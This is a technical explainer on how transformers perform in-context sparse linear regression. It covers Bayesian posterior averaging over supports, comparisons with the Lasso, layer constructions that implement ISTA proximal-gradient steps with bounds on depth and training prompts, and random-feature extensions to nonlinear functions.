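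The probability that coefficient j is non-zero, called its posterior inclusion probability, is the sum of the weights of all supports that contain position j. The Lasso returns only one set of positions, with no measure of uncertainty. As the noise goes to zero, the exponential dominates and only supports that fit the data exactly keep any weight. If all supports have size three, this reduces to the exhaustive search.

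### Why exact averaging becomes expensive

The sum over supports has 2^d terms. Restricting it to supports of size k or less still leaves on the order of d^k, far too many to list when d is 100 and k is 10. The usual workaround is to draw supports at random in proportion to their weights and average over the draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this by starting from one support and repeatedly adding, dropping or swapping a position. Two supports that fit well can differ in several positions, with only badly fitting supports in between, so a chain that changes one position at a time may take very long to get from one to the other.

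This problem is most serious at intermediate noise levels. When noise is very low, nearly all the posterior weight is on one support, and when it is very high, the posterior is close to the prior. Kumar and colleagues report that earlier guarantees covered only these two extremes or else required a number of examples proportional to d. For normally distributed inputs, they prove that a polynomial-time sampler works at any noise level once n exceeds k³ times a power of log d. The sampler first uses an ordinary sparse-recovery estimate to find the coefficients that clearly stand out from the noise. It then considers only supports that contain those positions, so it has to search randomly only over the uncertain positions.

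Even this result has little bearing on problems of the size used to study transformers. For k = 10, the bound exceeds 1,000 examples before constants and logarithms, so it is useful only when d is in the thousands or more. Researchers do not yet know whether a fast sampler can work with close to k examples.

### Transformers compared with Bayesian predictors

In 2023, Panwar and colleagues tested whether transformers behave like Bayesian predictors in general. In one experiment, they drew ten-dimensional coefficient vectors from a mixture of two normal distributions, centred at +3 and −3 on the first coordinate. The optimal prediction is a weighted average of two terms, with weights that depend on the prompt. The transformer's errors and the coefficients implied by its predictions almost exactly matched those of the optimal predictor. For two other tasks, they approximated the posterior mean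 by MCMC. The coefficients formed a 4 × 4 matrix of low rank in one task and a vector of eight entries, each either +1 or −1, in the other. The transformer again came close, and in places did slightly better than the sampler, presumably because the sampler was inexact.

They made no such comparison for sparse coefficients. They considered the exact posterior mean intractable and used the Lasso as a stand-in, without establishing whether the two are close. At d = 20 and s = 3, the calculation over all 1,140 supports shows that the posterior mean equals w* from four examples on, and that the Lasso is far from the posterior mean on short prompts. Their transformer's error curve followed the Lasso's. They took this match as consistent with Bayesian prediction, but on short prompts it is evidence against Bayesian prediction.

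Another of their experiments varied the number of supports used in training. Each label was a sum of ten terms chosen from 55 products of input coordinates, which allows about 29 billion supports, and training used only K of them, with K ranging from 10 to 5,000. When K was small, the model was accurate on the training supports and poor on others, as a Bayesian predictor would be. As K grew, the model became less accurate on the training supports and more accurate on new ones, until the two errors were almost equal and close to the Lasso's. A strictly Bayesian predictor would have kept using the list of training supports even at K = 5,000. The model may have been unable to store or search a list that long.

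In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer's predictions follow the simpler or the more complex of two explanations that both fit the prompt. They trained it on prompts of 39 examples with d = 10 or 20. In half of the prompts (the complex tasks) all d coefficients were non-zero, and in the other half (the simple tasks) only the first d/2 were. When a simple task has between d/2 and d examples, least squares on all coordinates and least squares on the first d/2 both fit the examples perfectly but give different predictions. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the fit on the first d/2. A model trained only on the complex tasks showed no such bias, so the bias comes from the training mixture, not the architecture.

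The paper explains the preference with the same kind of weighted average, with one term for each dimension and a penalty on the larger one. Without noise, once there are more than d/2 examples, a task with d non-zero coefficients would almost never produce labels that the first half of the columns can fit. If those columns do fit, the simple explanation therefore has probability one, so the transformer has to detect whether they fit. They are the same columns in every prompt, so it doesn't have to search over supports, which is the hard part of sparse regression. Together with Panwar's two-component mixture, this shows that transformers can weigh two hypotheses well, but leaves open how well they would handle a thousand.

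### LinearPFN and the exact posterior

In the most thorough check so far, *Linear PFN* (October 2026), Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues trained a transformer called LinearPFN to do spike-and-slab inference. It is a prior-data fitted network, which means it is trained on data simulated from a chosen prior and can then analyse a new dataset in a single pass. Garg's model also fits this description, but LinearPFN is meant as a working statistical tool. It handles 2 to 30 predictors and 20 to 2,000 noisy examples. Predictors and their pairwise products can have non-zero coefficients, but a product can have one only if both of its predictors do.

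The network has 31.5 million parameters and was trained on 2.4 million simulated datasets. Each entry of the data table has its own vector, and attention runs first across each row and then down each column. Separate outputs give the distribution of a new label, the posterior mean of each coefficient, and each coefficient's inclusion probability. Schiekiera's team trained the inclusion probabilities with the log loss on whether each simulated coefficient was non-zero. If the true probability is π, the expected loss of predicting p is −π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = π. *SelectPFN* (2026) uses the same argument for sparse nonlinear regression.

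Schiekiera and colleagues could compute the exact posterior because at most five predictors give no more than 1,450 possible supports. On new datasets from the training prior, the network's coefficient estimates correlated at 0.993 with the exact posterior means. The network ranked non-zero coefficients above zero ones almost as well as the exact posterior did.

They then took real tables of social-science data and simulated labels for them, so that the true coefficients were known. They balanced this benchmark so that dense and nearly noiseless problems, which are rare in training, appeared as often as the others. On its 2,299 small datasets, the exact posterior mean had a root-mean-square coefficient error of 0.050, and the network's was 0.015 (30%) higher. A correlation of 0.993 can thus accompany a noticeable loss of accuracy, probably because the benchmark gives more weight to problems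 that the network saw less often. On larger problems, the network was compared with an MCMC sampler, and its error was 0.009 higher.

The 1,450 supports are about as many as in Garg's task, so the number of supports alone can't explain why Garg's model was so far from the optimum. But the data are very different. Five predictors and their products make 15 candidates, and the comparisons with the exact posterior used at least about 30 examples. That is enough even for ordinary least squares, so the comparisons don't cover the difficult case of fewer examples than unknowns.

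The full benchmark has 10,000 datasets and five classical baselines. Stability selection runs the Lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the effects that the Lasso often selects. glinternet and hierNet are Lasso variants that account for the rule about products, and SuSiE approximates a Bayesian posterior as a sum of single effects. In the table, AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen non-zero coefficient above a zero one. F₁ combines the share of selected effects that are real with the share of real effects that the method selects.

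| Method | AUC | F₁ | Coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearPFN | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.041 |
| hierNet | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.042 |
| SuSiE | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.051 |
| Lasso | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.049 |
| Stability selection | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.068 |
| glinternet | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.044 |

LinearPFN is clearly best at finding the non-zero coefficients but only matches hierNet at estimating them. The Lasso's low F₁ is partly due to cross-validation, which picks the penalty that gives the best predictions and usually keeps many irrelevant effects with small coefficients. The coefficient error column is more relevant than F₁ for predicting a query's label.

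LinearPFN also has the advantage that the labels come from its own training prior. Schiekiera's team tested this by changing the coefficient sizes, the number and strength of the products, or the shape of the noise. The network kept its lead in selection each time, but with many strong products its coefficient error rose to 0.064, and three baselines had lower error.

The network's main advantage is speed on problems too large for exact enumeration. With ten predictors there are 55 candidates, which form about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ possible sets before the rule about products excludes some. The MCMC sampler took a median of 57 seconds on one processor thread and failed its convergence checks in 7% of runs. The network took about six seconds on the same thread and datasets, and 0.03 seconds on a graphics processor.

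*Prior-data fitted networks for variable selection* (2026) presents two more networks that estimate inclusion probabilities, and finds that they often outperform existing methods, including a spike-and-slab method, on both partly simulated and real data. A network can outperform a conventional spike-and-slab analysis without beating the best possible predictor, because that analysis is optimal only if its prior matches the process that produced the data.

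### Sampling several answers and voting

All of these networks answer in one pass. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* studies what a transformer could gain from repeated passes with some randomness, on tasks whose k non-zero coefficients all equal 1. One attention layer, with weights set by hand, takes a gradient step on the squared error. The procedure then replaces negative entries in the result with zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and uses them as probabilities for drawing k positions. These positions become the next guess, and the cycle repeats. A greedy version takes the k largest entries instead of sampling.

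For one noiseless example and k = 1, the paper proves that the greedy version finds the right position with probability at most 2/d + 1/2^(d−1), because it tends to cycle through wrong guesses. With enough steps, random draws followed by a majority vote succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/2^(d−1). In simulations with d = 10, the greedy version was right about 20% of the time, while voting reached high accuracy. Randomness helps because wrong guesses keep changing until one happens to be right. The correct guess leaves no residual, so the gradient is zero and the procedure stays there.

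Voting works only if the correct candidate is the most likely result of a single run. If its probability exceeds every other candidate's by at least Δ, a vote over N runs fails with probability at most M·exp(−NΔ²/2), where M is the number of candidates. For 1,140 candidates and a margin Δ of 0.1, about 2,300 runs bring this bound down to 1%.

The paper's general guarantee for longer prompts is very loose. It requires n ≥ (6k + 3σ)⁴, or about 105,000 noiseless examples when k = 3. But a single noiseless example determines the answer, since two different sets of three normally distributed inputs almost never have the same sum. The result for one example is therefore more informative. It shows that a simple attention layer can find a sparse vector by random search if it runs many times, though the paper includes no transformer trained to do this.

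## How can transformer layers carry out the Lasso's proximal-gradient steps?

One transformer layer can perform one ISTA step exactly, with attention computing the gradient of the squared error and the MLP applying soft-thresholding. Bai and colleagues proved this in 2023 by constructing suitable weights. A deep enough transformer can therefore solve the Lasso to any accuracy. However, for prompts with d = 20 and n = 10, their general guarantee requires hundreds or thousands of layers, while models trained on this task usually have 12.

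### One layer, one step

Apart from some padding, each token in the construction has the form

hᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, w, 1, tᵢ).

The slot w holds the current estimate of the coefficients, which starts at zero and is the same in every token. The constant 1 supplies fixed offsets, and tᵢ is 1 for an example and 0 for the query, whose label slot is also 0. Each token takes 2d + 3 numbers, or 43 for d = 20, so it would fit into the 64-number vectors of the network that Bai's team trained.

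The residual of example j is rⱼ = w·xⱼ − yⱼ. The gradient of the squared error is Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ, so the layer has to add up the inputs, each weighted by its residual. Bai's attention computes its weights by passing inner products through ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) and dividing by the number of tokens, n + 1. These weights can't be negative, so the layer uses two heads to represent residuals of either sign, with r = ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r).

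For the first head, the appendix of the paper gives these choices (leaving out entries that are zero for the squared error):

- Q₁hᵢ = (½w, −½, −2)
- K₁hⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ, R(1 − tⱼ))
- V₁hⱼ = −(2η(n + 1)/n)·xⱼ, written into the w slot

Here η is the step size, and R is an upper bound on |w·x| for any input x and any estimate w that can occur. The second head flips the signs of ½w, −½ and the value vector. All these entries are linear functions of the token, as attention requires.

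The first head's inner product is ½rⱼ − 2R(1 − tⱼ). For an example, tⱼ is 1 and only ½rⱼ remains. For the query it is ½w·x_query − 2R, which is negative, so ReLU gives the query no weight. Without this term, the layer would treat the query as an example with label 0. (In the paper's own check of this calculation, t appears the wrong way round, but the matrices are right.)

Adding the two heads to the old contents of the slot gives

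w − (η/n) Σⱼ 2[ReLU(½rⱼ) − ReLU(−½rⱼ)] xⱼ = w − (η/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y).

With η = n/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, this is exactly ISTA's gradient step.

The MLP then has to replace each coefficient z in the slot by S_τ(z), with τ = λ/L. Since a layer adds the MLP's output to what is already there, the MLP must produce the difference:

S_τ(z) − z = ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(−z − τ) − ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

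This takes four hidden units per coefficient, or 4d in total, although the paper's theorem gives a width of 2d. A shorter formula, S_τ(z) − z = ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(z + τ) + τ, needs only two units per coefficient, plus one unit that can supply the constant τ for all of them. The total is then 2d + 1, one more than the theorem states.

In the three-coefficient example from the first section, the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both labels are 2, and L is 3, so η is 2/3. At w = 0, both residuals are −2. The first head gives both examples zero weight. The second head gives each example a weight of ReLU(1) = 1 and a value vector of 2xⱼ. The layer divides the sum of these vectors by the number of tokens, three, and adds the result, (2/3)(x₁ + x₂) = (0.667, 0.667, 1.333), to the slot. For λ = 0.3, the MLP then moves each entry 0.1 towards zero, leaving (0.567, 0.567, 1.233).

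After the last step, one more attention layer computes the prediction. Two heads compute ReLU(w·x_query) and ReLU(−w·x_query) and write their difference, which is w·x_query, into the query's empty label slot. Running k steps therefore takes k + 1 layers. All the step layers have the same weights, so a looped transformer like that of Yang and colleagues would need to store only one step layer.

### Running the steps on the small example

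The table continues the calculation. The last column is the amount by which the Lasso objective exceeds its minimum.

| Step | w₁ and w₂ | w₃ | Prediction for (1, 1, 0) | Excess objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 1.233 | 1.133 | 0.1725 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 1.267 | 1.067 | 0.1625 |
| 12 | 0.200 | 1.600 | 0.400 | 0.0625 |
| 18 | 0 | 1.800 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 19 | 0 | 1.833 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Lasso solution | 0 | 1.850 | 0 | 0 |

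A 12-layer transformer built this way would run 11 steps and predict 0.47 for a query whose true label is 0.

Progress is slow because the first gradient step already fits the labels exactly, with the minimum-norm solution. Thresholding then leaves both residuals at −0.2, where they stay until step 18. Until then, each gradient step adds 0.067 to the two wrong coefficients and 0.133 to the right one, and thresholding subtracts 0.1 from all three. Each iteration therefore lowers w₁ and w₂ by 1/30 and raises w₃ by 1/30. These changes don't affect the predictions for the two examples, so only the penalty drives the estimate in this direction, at a constant speed proportional to λ.

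For a small λ, the wrong coefficients reach zero after about 6/λ − 2 steps, which is 18 steps for λ = 0.3 and 198 for λ = 0.03. A smaller penalty shrinks w₃ less but needs more steps.

From step 18 on, the remaining error in w₃ shrinks by a factor of three at every step. Convergence by a constant factor per step is called linear, or geometric. Bredies and Lorenz (2007), in *Linear convergence of iterative soft-thresholding*, prove that the algorithm converges linearly in almost every case. *Local Linear Convergence of ISTA and FISTA on the LASSO Problem* (2015) shows that ISTA eventually converges linearly under a condition on the solution. Garrigos, Rosasco and Villa (2017), in *Thresholding gradient methods in Hilbert spaces*, need no assumption about X. They prove that after finitely many steps ISTA's iterates are nonzero only within a fixed set of positions containing the solution's support,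 and they derive linear convergence from this.

These results are of limited help for a fixed-depth network, because the network may end before the fast stage begins. In the example, that stage begins at step 18.

### How many layers does the general guarantee need?

Theorem 10 in Bai's paper covers every prompt that satisfies two conditions. The largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n must be at most β, and the Lasso solution ŵ must have length at most B/2. Both numbers are fixed in advance, along with the penalty and a tolerance ε. There is then a single transformer with

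⌈βB²/ε⌉ + 1 layers

and two heads per layer whose final estimate brings the Lasso objective, divided by n, to within ε of its minimum. The brackets mean rounding up. The stated MLP width is at most 2d, with the correction above.

The bound comes from ISTA's standard 1/k rate. Because the theorem requires B to be twice the length of ŵ, the proof needs only an eighth as many steps as the theorem allows.

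For Garg's task with ten examples, β = 6 would cover roughly nine prompts in ten. Three standard normal coefficients have a squared length of 3 on average, so B² can be set to 12. The tolerance ε has to be small, because ε = 0.1 would allow a predictor that makes no use of sparsity. With the penalty weight α = 0.01 that Garg's team used, the minimum-norm fit has no squared error and typically a penalty of at most 0.055, so it lies within 0.055 of the minimum Lasso objective. With ε = 0.01, the theorem gives 7,200 layers, while its proof gives about 900.

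Even then, the theorem bounds the objective, not the prediction error. At step 12 of the small example, the excess objective is 0.0625 (0.031 after dividing by n), but the prediction is still off by 0.4.

These numbers are upper bounds on the depth needed, so a shallower network might also be enough. ISTA often converges much faster than its general bound. In the small example, the bound L‖ŵ‖²/(2k) at step 18 is 0.29, more than a hundred times the true excess.

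However, ISTA itself can move only so fast. Every gradient Xᵀ(Xw − y) is a linear combination of the example inputs, so the part of the estimate orthogonal to those inputs can change only through soft-thresholding. One thresholding step moves each coefficient by at most λ/L, and therefore the whole vector by at most √d·λ/L.

With α = 0.01 and a step size of 1/6, soft-thresholding moves each coefficient by at most 0.0017 per step and the whole vector by at most 0.0075. In a typical ten-example prompt, half of the squared length of w* is orthogonal to the inputs, so the estimate must move about 1.22 in those directions. Twelve steps move it by at most 0.09, which leaves a normalised error of at least 0.43. Garg's 12-layer transformer had a normalised error of 0.09. ISTA would need at least 95 steps to match that, and doubling the step size would only lower the minimum error after 12 steps to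 about 0.36.

Garg's transformer therefore can't be running one step of plain ISTA per layer with this penalty. It might use a larger penalty, which moves the estimate faster but shrinks the true coefficients more. It might also vary the thresholds or matrices across layers, as the learned solvers in a later section do.

The bound of 900 layers also depends on the choice of algorithm, so a different construction could be much shallower. FISTA's standard error bound, 2L‖ŵ‖²/(k + 1)², falls to the same tolerance of 0.01 in about 60 steps instead of 900. Bai's team did not build FISTA, but their layer could run it with a second slot for the previous estimate. Each new step would start from a weighted combination of the thresholded vector and the previous estimate, which an MLP with one hidden layer can compute.

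### Why can ISTA converge faster when there are enough examples?

The 1/k rate covers the worst case, in which the objective is flat in some directions. If the squared error curved upwards in every direction, gradient steps would converge geometrically from the start. The squared error can't do this when there are fewer examples than coefficients, because X then sends some nonzero vectors to zero.

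Curvature in every direction is more than the argument needs, as Agarwal, Negahban and Wainwright showed in *Fast global convergence of gradient methods for high-dimensional statistical recovery* (2011), a longer version of a 2010 paper. It is enough if the objective is curved in a restricted set of directions and the algorithm approaches the solution only along those. For the Lasso, the useful directions are nearly sparse vectors. Bai's version of this condition, called restricted strong convexity, requires that for every vector v

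‖Xv‖²/n ≥ c‖v‖² − c′ (log d / n) ‖v‖₁²,

where c and c′ are positive constants. If v has s non-zero entries, ‖v‖₁² is at most s‖v‖², and the right-hand side is at least (c − c′·s·log(d)/n)‖v‖². This is positive once n is large enough compared with s·log d. For a vector spread evenly over many coordinates, ‖v‖₁² is much larger and the right-hand side can be negative, so the condition allows the objective to be flat in that direction.

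It remains to show that ISTA's errors are nearly sparse. Suppose that α, the penalty in the objective divided by n, is at least twice the largest chance correlation between a column of X and the noise, also divided by n. Bai's team then prove that every vector w satisfies

‖w − w*‖₁ ≤ 4√s ‖w − w*‖ + 2g/α,

where g is the amount by which the objective at w, again divided by n, exceeds its value at w*. As the steps reduce the objective, the last term shrinks. What remains is an error whose sum of absolute values is only a multiple of √s times its length, as for a sparse vector.

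The proof divides the ISTA run into two stages. In the first, the excess objective shrinks at the 1/k rate until it is small compared with the noise variance σ², which takes a number of steps proportional to β‖ŵ‖²/σ². In the second, the squared distance to the Lasso solution falls by a factor of about 1 + c/(6β) per step, down to a floor at most on the order of the Lasso's own squared error. More steps after that would improve the predictions little.

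The three-coefficient example doesn't satisfy a useful version of the condition. Its flat direction, (1, 1, −1), counts as nearly sparse by this standard, because almost every vector with so few coordinates does. The example's wrong coefficients therefore shrink by a constant amount at each step rather than by a constant factor.

### The guarantee for noisy sparse regression

Theorem 11 applies this analysis to standard normal inputs and labels with normal noise of variance σ². The true vector w* has at most s non-zero entries and length at most B*, and n is at least a constant times s·log(d/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ over the examples, the transformer's expected squared error on a new noisy label is at most

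σ² (1 + C·s·log(d/δ)/n),

where C is a constant. The leading σ² is the noise in the new label, which nobody can predict. The rest is the standard error rate of the Lasso, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. One transformer works for every s that satisfies the condition on n, because its penalty depends on σ, d, n and δ but not on s.

Up to logarithmic factors, the required number of layers is proportional to

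(B*²/σ²)(1 + d/n).

The first factor is a signal-to-noise ratio, since w*·x has variance ‖w*‖². The second comes from β, which is larger for shorter prompts and requires smaller steps.

With B*² = 3, d = 20 and n = 10, the expression equals 36 for σ = 0.5, 900 for σ = 0.1 and 90,000 for σ = 0.01. These figures leave out large constants. The proof's logarithmic term alone adds more than 500 layers per unit of the logarithm.

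The condition on n is even further from the experiments. With the proof's constants, it requires at least 12,800·s·log d examples, or about 115,000 for d = 20 and s = 3, so the theorem doesn't cover ten-example prompts. It is still useful for showing how depth scales with noise and dimension, and the constants probably reflect the proof technique more than the behaviour of ISTA.

The bound on the number of layers goes to infinity as the noise level σ goes to zero, because the penalty is proportional to σ and, as in the small example, a smaller penalty moves the estimate more slowly. Garg's task has noiseless labels, so the theorem gives no finite depth for it.

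The construction needs infinite depth only if the error must be exactly zero, which no trained network achieves either. The proof requires a penalty large enough to dominate the noise, and a penalty chosen for σ = 0.1 is also large enough when there is no noise. A transformer built for σ = 0.1 can therefore handle noiseless prompts with a squared error of order 0.01·s·log(d)/n.

### How many training prompts would be enough?

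Everything so far concerns weights that someone has written down. In Theorem 22, Bai and colleagues consider a transformer that learns its weights from m training prompts. The network has the depth of Theorem 11, two heads per layer, an MLP of width 2d and a limit on the size of its weights. With probability at least 1 − ξ over the training prompts, its error exceeds the unavoidable noise by at most the order of

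√( [ (B*/σ)⁴ d² (1 + d/n)² + log(1/ξ) ] / m ) + σ²·s·log(d)/n,

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the Lasso's error again. The first is the cost of learning from a limited number of prompts, and it halves when m is four times as large.

For d = 20, n = 10, B*² = 3 and σ = 0.1, the first term is about 18,000/√m. Garg's training run used about 32 million prompts, which makes this term 3.2. Always predicting zero has an error of 3 above the noise, so the bound is uninformative at that scale. Reducing the first term to 0.01 would take more than three trillion prompts, even ignoring the hidden constants. Garg's transformer learned to use sparsity with far fewer. Like the depth bounds, this bound is much too loose to predict experimental results.

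The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest possible training loss. It doesn't cover gradient-based training, which can stall well above that loss, as the first attempt in Bai's own sparse experiment suggests.

Even with perfect training, the theorem bounds only the prediction error. The proof uses the construction to show that at least one set of weights predicts well, which implies that the trained network predicts about as well. The trained network may use completely different internal steps, so researchers have to examine its internal computations to find out which steps it uses.

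### What the construction assumes about the network

The construction's biggest difference from a standard transformer is that its attention uses ReLU instead of softmax. It also has no layer normalisation, which in GPT-2-type networks rescales each token's vector and would change the exact coefficients held in a reserved slot of that vector. A trained network has no reserved slot, and it could store an estimate in a rotated or compressed form, or not store one at all.

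Another assumption is that inputs, labels and estimates stay within known limits. The limit R keeps the query out of the sum, and β sets the step size. Normally distributed inputs are unbounded, so the guarantee can hold only with high probability. A classical solver can compute L for each dataset, but this transformer uses the same β for every prompt. If β is too small, the steps overshoot and may diverge on some prompts, but a β large enough for nearly all prompts makes the steps shorter than necessary on most of them.

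The prompt format matters less. In prompts like Garg's, inputs and labels are separate tokens, and each token attends only to earlier ones. Bai's team show that two extra layers with three heads each can copy every input into the token of its label. A slightly modified version of the construction then works with one-directional attention, though it still uses ReLU.

Later work removed the need for ReLU. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that multi-head softmax attention can approximate gradient descent on convex losses by first approximating ReLU-like functions. *Transformers with Signatures*, published in November 2026, gives a softmax construction for the Lasso itself, with one-directional attention and two heads per layer. According to that paper, earlier in-context Lasso constructions relied mainly on unmasked, linear, ReLU or sigmoid attention.

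Softmax weights are always positive and sum to 1, so a single weight can't simply equal a residual. The construction gets around this with an extra token at the start of the prompt that contains only zeros. For example j, the two heads compute the scores −A + b·rⱼ and −A − b·rⱼ, where A is large and b is small. The zero token has a score of 0 and takes almost all the weight in both heads. The examples' weights are then close to e^(−A + b·rⱼ) and e^(−A − b·rⱼ). The value vectors have opposite signs in the two heads and contain the factor e^A/(2b), so each input xⱼ ends up multiplied by about

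(e^(b·rⱼ) − e^(−b·rⱼ)) / (2b) ≈ rⱼ.

For b = 0.1 and a residual of 2, this gives 2.013. The MLP thresholds the coefficients exactly and clips each one to a fixed range, using 4d + 1 units for d coefficients.

Unlike in the ReLU version, each layer now makes a small error. The total error is at most the sum of the layers' errors, because an exact proximal-gradient step never moves two estimates further apart. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) also uses inexact proximal-gradient steps on a Lasso, with two layers per step.

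The softmax construction is very sensitive to small changes in the attention weights. With A = 10 and b = 0.1, a typical example has an attention weight of about 0.00005, which the value matrix multiplies by about 110,000 to recover the residual. Changing the weight by one ten-millionth would shift that residual by about 0.01. Training seems unlikely to find such a solution, although a network could approximate the same step in other ways.

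The new construction has depth of order K²R²d/γ, where K now bounds the length of the inputs and the size of the labels, R bounds each coefficient, and γ is the tolerance in the objective divided by n. For d = 20, with K² = 20, R = 2 and γ = 0.01, this comes to 160,000 layers before constants, compared with 7,200 for Bai's construction. The increase comes from a shorter step and a cruder bound on the size of the solution, and has little to do with softmax itself.

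## Can the same steps be used to learn functions that are not linear?

In theory, they can. The proximal-gradient layers need a prediction that is linear in its coefficients, but the prediction can depend on the inputs in any way. For example, 2 − 3x² is a linear combination of the features 1 and x², even though it is not linear in x. If early layers turn each input into a list of features, later layers can run the Lasso on those features. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that one fixed list of features can be used for a whole class of functions, and that a transformer can then find the coefficients from noisy examples in the prompt.

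Fixing the features and adjusting only their coefficients also keeps the problem convex, so it has no false minima. Suppose the labels follow a narrow bump whose centre changes from prompt to prompt. Gradient descent on the position of the centre, rather than on coefficients, can stall because a guess far from the true bump barely overlaps it and a small move hardly changes the error.

### Which functions can share one list of features?

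The theory builds on a 1993 theorem by the statistician Andrew Barron. A function can often be written as a mixture of waves cos(ω·x + θ), where ω sets a wave's direction and frequency and |F(ω)| is its strength. Barron's condition is that

C = ∫ ‖ω‖ |F(ω)| dω

is finite. Fast waves count for more, so C is large for functions that change quickly. The condition also rules out jumps and sharp corners.

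Barron proved that p neurons can approximate such a function on the unit ball with mean squared error at most 4C²/p. The dimension affects this bound only through C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, attributes such rates to the function's Fourier structure and to Maurey's lemma, which shows that a small random sample of terms can approximate the average of many.

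This theorem alone is not enough for in-context learning, because Barron chooses the neurons after seeing the function, while a transformer's weights, and hence its features, are fixed before the prompt arrives. Barron also proved that no fixed list of p features can match his rate for all functions with the same C. The squared error for the worst function shrinks no faster than about p^(−2/d), so in 20 dimensions, halving the error can take a thousand times as many features.

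A stronger condition on the class gets round this limit. Let g(ω) be the largest strength that any function in the class gives to frequency ω, and let C now stand for ∫‖ω‖g(ω)dω. If this is finite, all the functions draw on the same limited supply of waves. For example, take bumps of width 0.2,

f(x) = A·exp(−(x − c)²/0.08),

on the interval from −1 to 1, with any centre c and a height A between −1 and 1. Moving a bump changes the θ of each wave but not its strength, so the whole class has the same C as a single bump of height 1, which is about 4.

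### How many features are enough?

The argument is easiest to follow with waves as features. Draw m frequencies at random, with probability proportional to ‖ω‖g(ω), and give each frequency two features:

sin(ω·x)/‖ω‖ and (cos(ω·x) − 1)/‖ω‖.

Both lie between −1 and 1 for inputs of length at most 1. For any f in the class, some weighted sum of these features is an average of m random terms, each at most C in size and with mean f(x) − f(0). The average has mean squared error at most C²/m. A constant feature adds f(0).

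For the bumps, an error of 0.01 takes about 1,600 frequencies, or 3,201 features including the constant. A bump of height 1 at the centre has a variance of about 0.11 over the interval, so an error of 0.01 is meaningfully small. This guarantee holds on average over tasks. To cover every function in the class at once, m has to grow with the logarithm of the number of noticeably different functions.

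Each coefficient has absolute value at most C/m, so the absolute values of all the coefficients sum to at most √2·C + |f(0)|. This limit, denoted G, does not depend on how many frequencies are drawn.

An MLP can compute the features because each wave depends only on one number, ω·x, and ReLU units can approximate any continuous function of one bounded number with straight line segments.

### Why use the Lasso on these features?

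The list may contain far more features than the prompt has examples. Write φ(x) for the p features of an input, a for their coefficients and a* for the good coefficients described above. The Lasso minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − a·φ(xᵢ))² + α‖a‖₁.

The solution â can't have a higher objective than a*. Setting the small approximation error aside, this gives

(1/2n) Σᵢ ((â − a*)·φ(xᵢ))² ≤ ρ‖â − a*‖₁ + α(‖a*‖₁ − ‖â‖₁),

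where ρ is the largest chance correlation between a feature and the noise, divided by n. If α is at least ρ, the right-hand side is at most 2α‖a*‖₁, and hence at most 2αG. The number of features enters only through ρ, which is roughly σ√(2·log p/n). Going from a thousand features to a million increases it by a factor of only 1.4.

This argument doesn't require restricted isometry, which would fail here because waves of similar frequency are almost identical. However, extending the bound from the examples to a new query adds a term of order G²√(log p/n), so the total error falls as 1/√n, more slowly than the classical rate of 1/n for sparse coefficients.

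Ridge regression on the same features has a guarantee of order

√p‖a*‖ · (√p‖a*‖ + σ) / √n,

which uses the Euclidean length of a* instead of the sum of its absolute values. If a single feature carries all the weight, √p‖a*‖ is √p times ‖a*‖₁, and the bound is up to p times worse than the Lasso's, apart from the logarithm. For three active features out of 1,000, with independent standard normal features and no noise, the bound from *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* puts about 40 examples as enough for basis pursuit. With 10,000 features it rises to about 54. The minimum-norm fit still has a normalised error of 0.90 in the first case and 0.99 in the second with 100 examples, and no ridge penalty improves on it.

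The coefficients of the randomly drawn waves are instead spread evenly, so √p‖a*‖ is at most about √2·C if ridge leaves the constant unpenalised, and ridge then has as good a guarantee as the Lasso. The ℓ₁ penalty therefore isn't essential for a class like the bumps. It is valuable when each task uses a few features from a long list, and it covers both cases, so we don't need to know in advance which one applies.

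### The final bound

Proximal-gradient steps must now solve this Lasso. With p features between −1 and 1, the largest eigenvalue, which sets the step size, is at most p. After k exact steps from zero, the objective exceeds its value at a* by at most pG²/(2k). *Generalization of Transformer-Based Neural Quantum States via In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a later version of the construction that runs (L − 1)/2 steps in L layers. This version solves two Lasso problems in parallel because each prediction consists of two numbers.

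Attention only approximates the gradient here, and the errors add up over successive steps, as in the softmax construction. If each step adds an error of at most δ, a prediction after k steps is off by at most √p·kδ. With 3,201 features and 100 steps, keeping this bound below 0.01 requires δ to be at most about two millionths.

Together, these steps prove that there is a single transformer whose average squared error, beyond the noise in the new label, is at most of the order of

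C²/p + G(G + σ)√(log p/n) + pG²/L.

- C measures how quickly the functions in the class vary.
- G bounds the sum of absolute coefficients.
- p is the number of features, and each token needs a little over 2p numbers to store the features and the coefficients.
- n is the number of examples in the prompt.
- σ is the standard deviation of the label noise.
- L is the number of layers.

The three terms in the bound come from using finitely many features, having limited and noisy data, and stopping the solver early. The bound assumes that the inputs are independent and lie in the unit ball, that attention errors are small enough to ignore, and that there are enough layers to make the last term no larger than the second. Using more features reduces the first term but requires more layers.

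### How large would the transformer have to be?

For the bumps, G is about 6.6. With a noise level of 0.1, bringing each term down to 0.01 takes 3,201 features, 160 million examples and 14 million layers, ignoring constant factors. The depth falls to about 1,600 layers after allowing for the even spread of the coefficients and treating the constant feature separately. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024, has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token, so it is wide enough for the construction but has far too few layers.

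The example count is even less realistic. Tasks differ in only two numbers, the bump's height and centre, so a method designed for bumps would need only a handful of examples. The bound doesn't take this structure into account, but a model trained on bumps could learn it.

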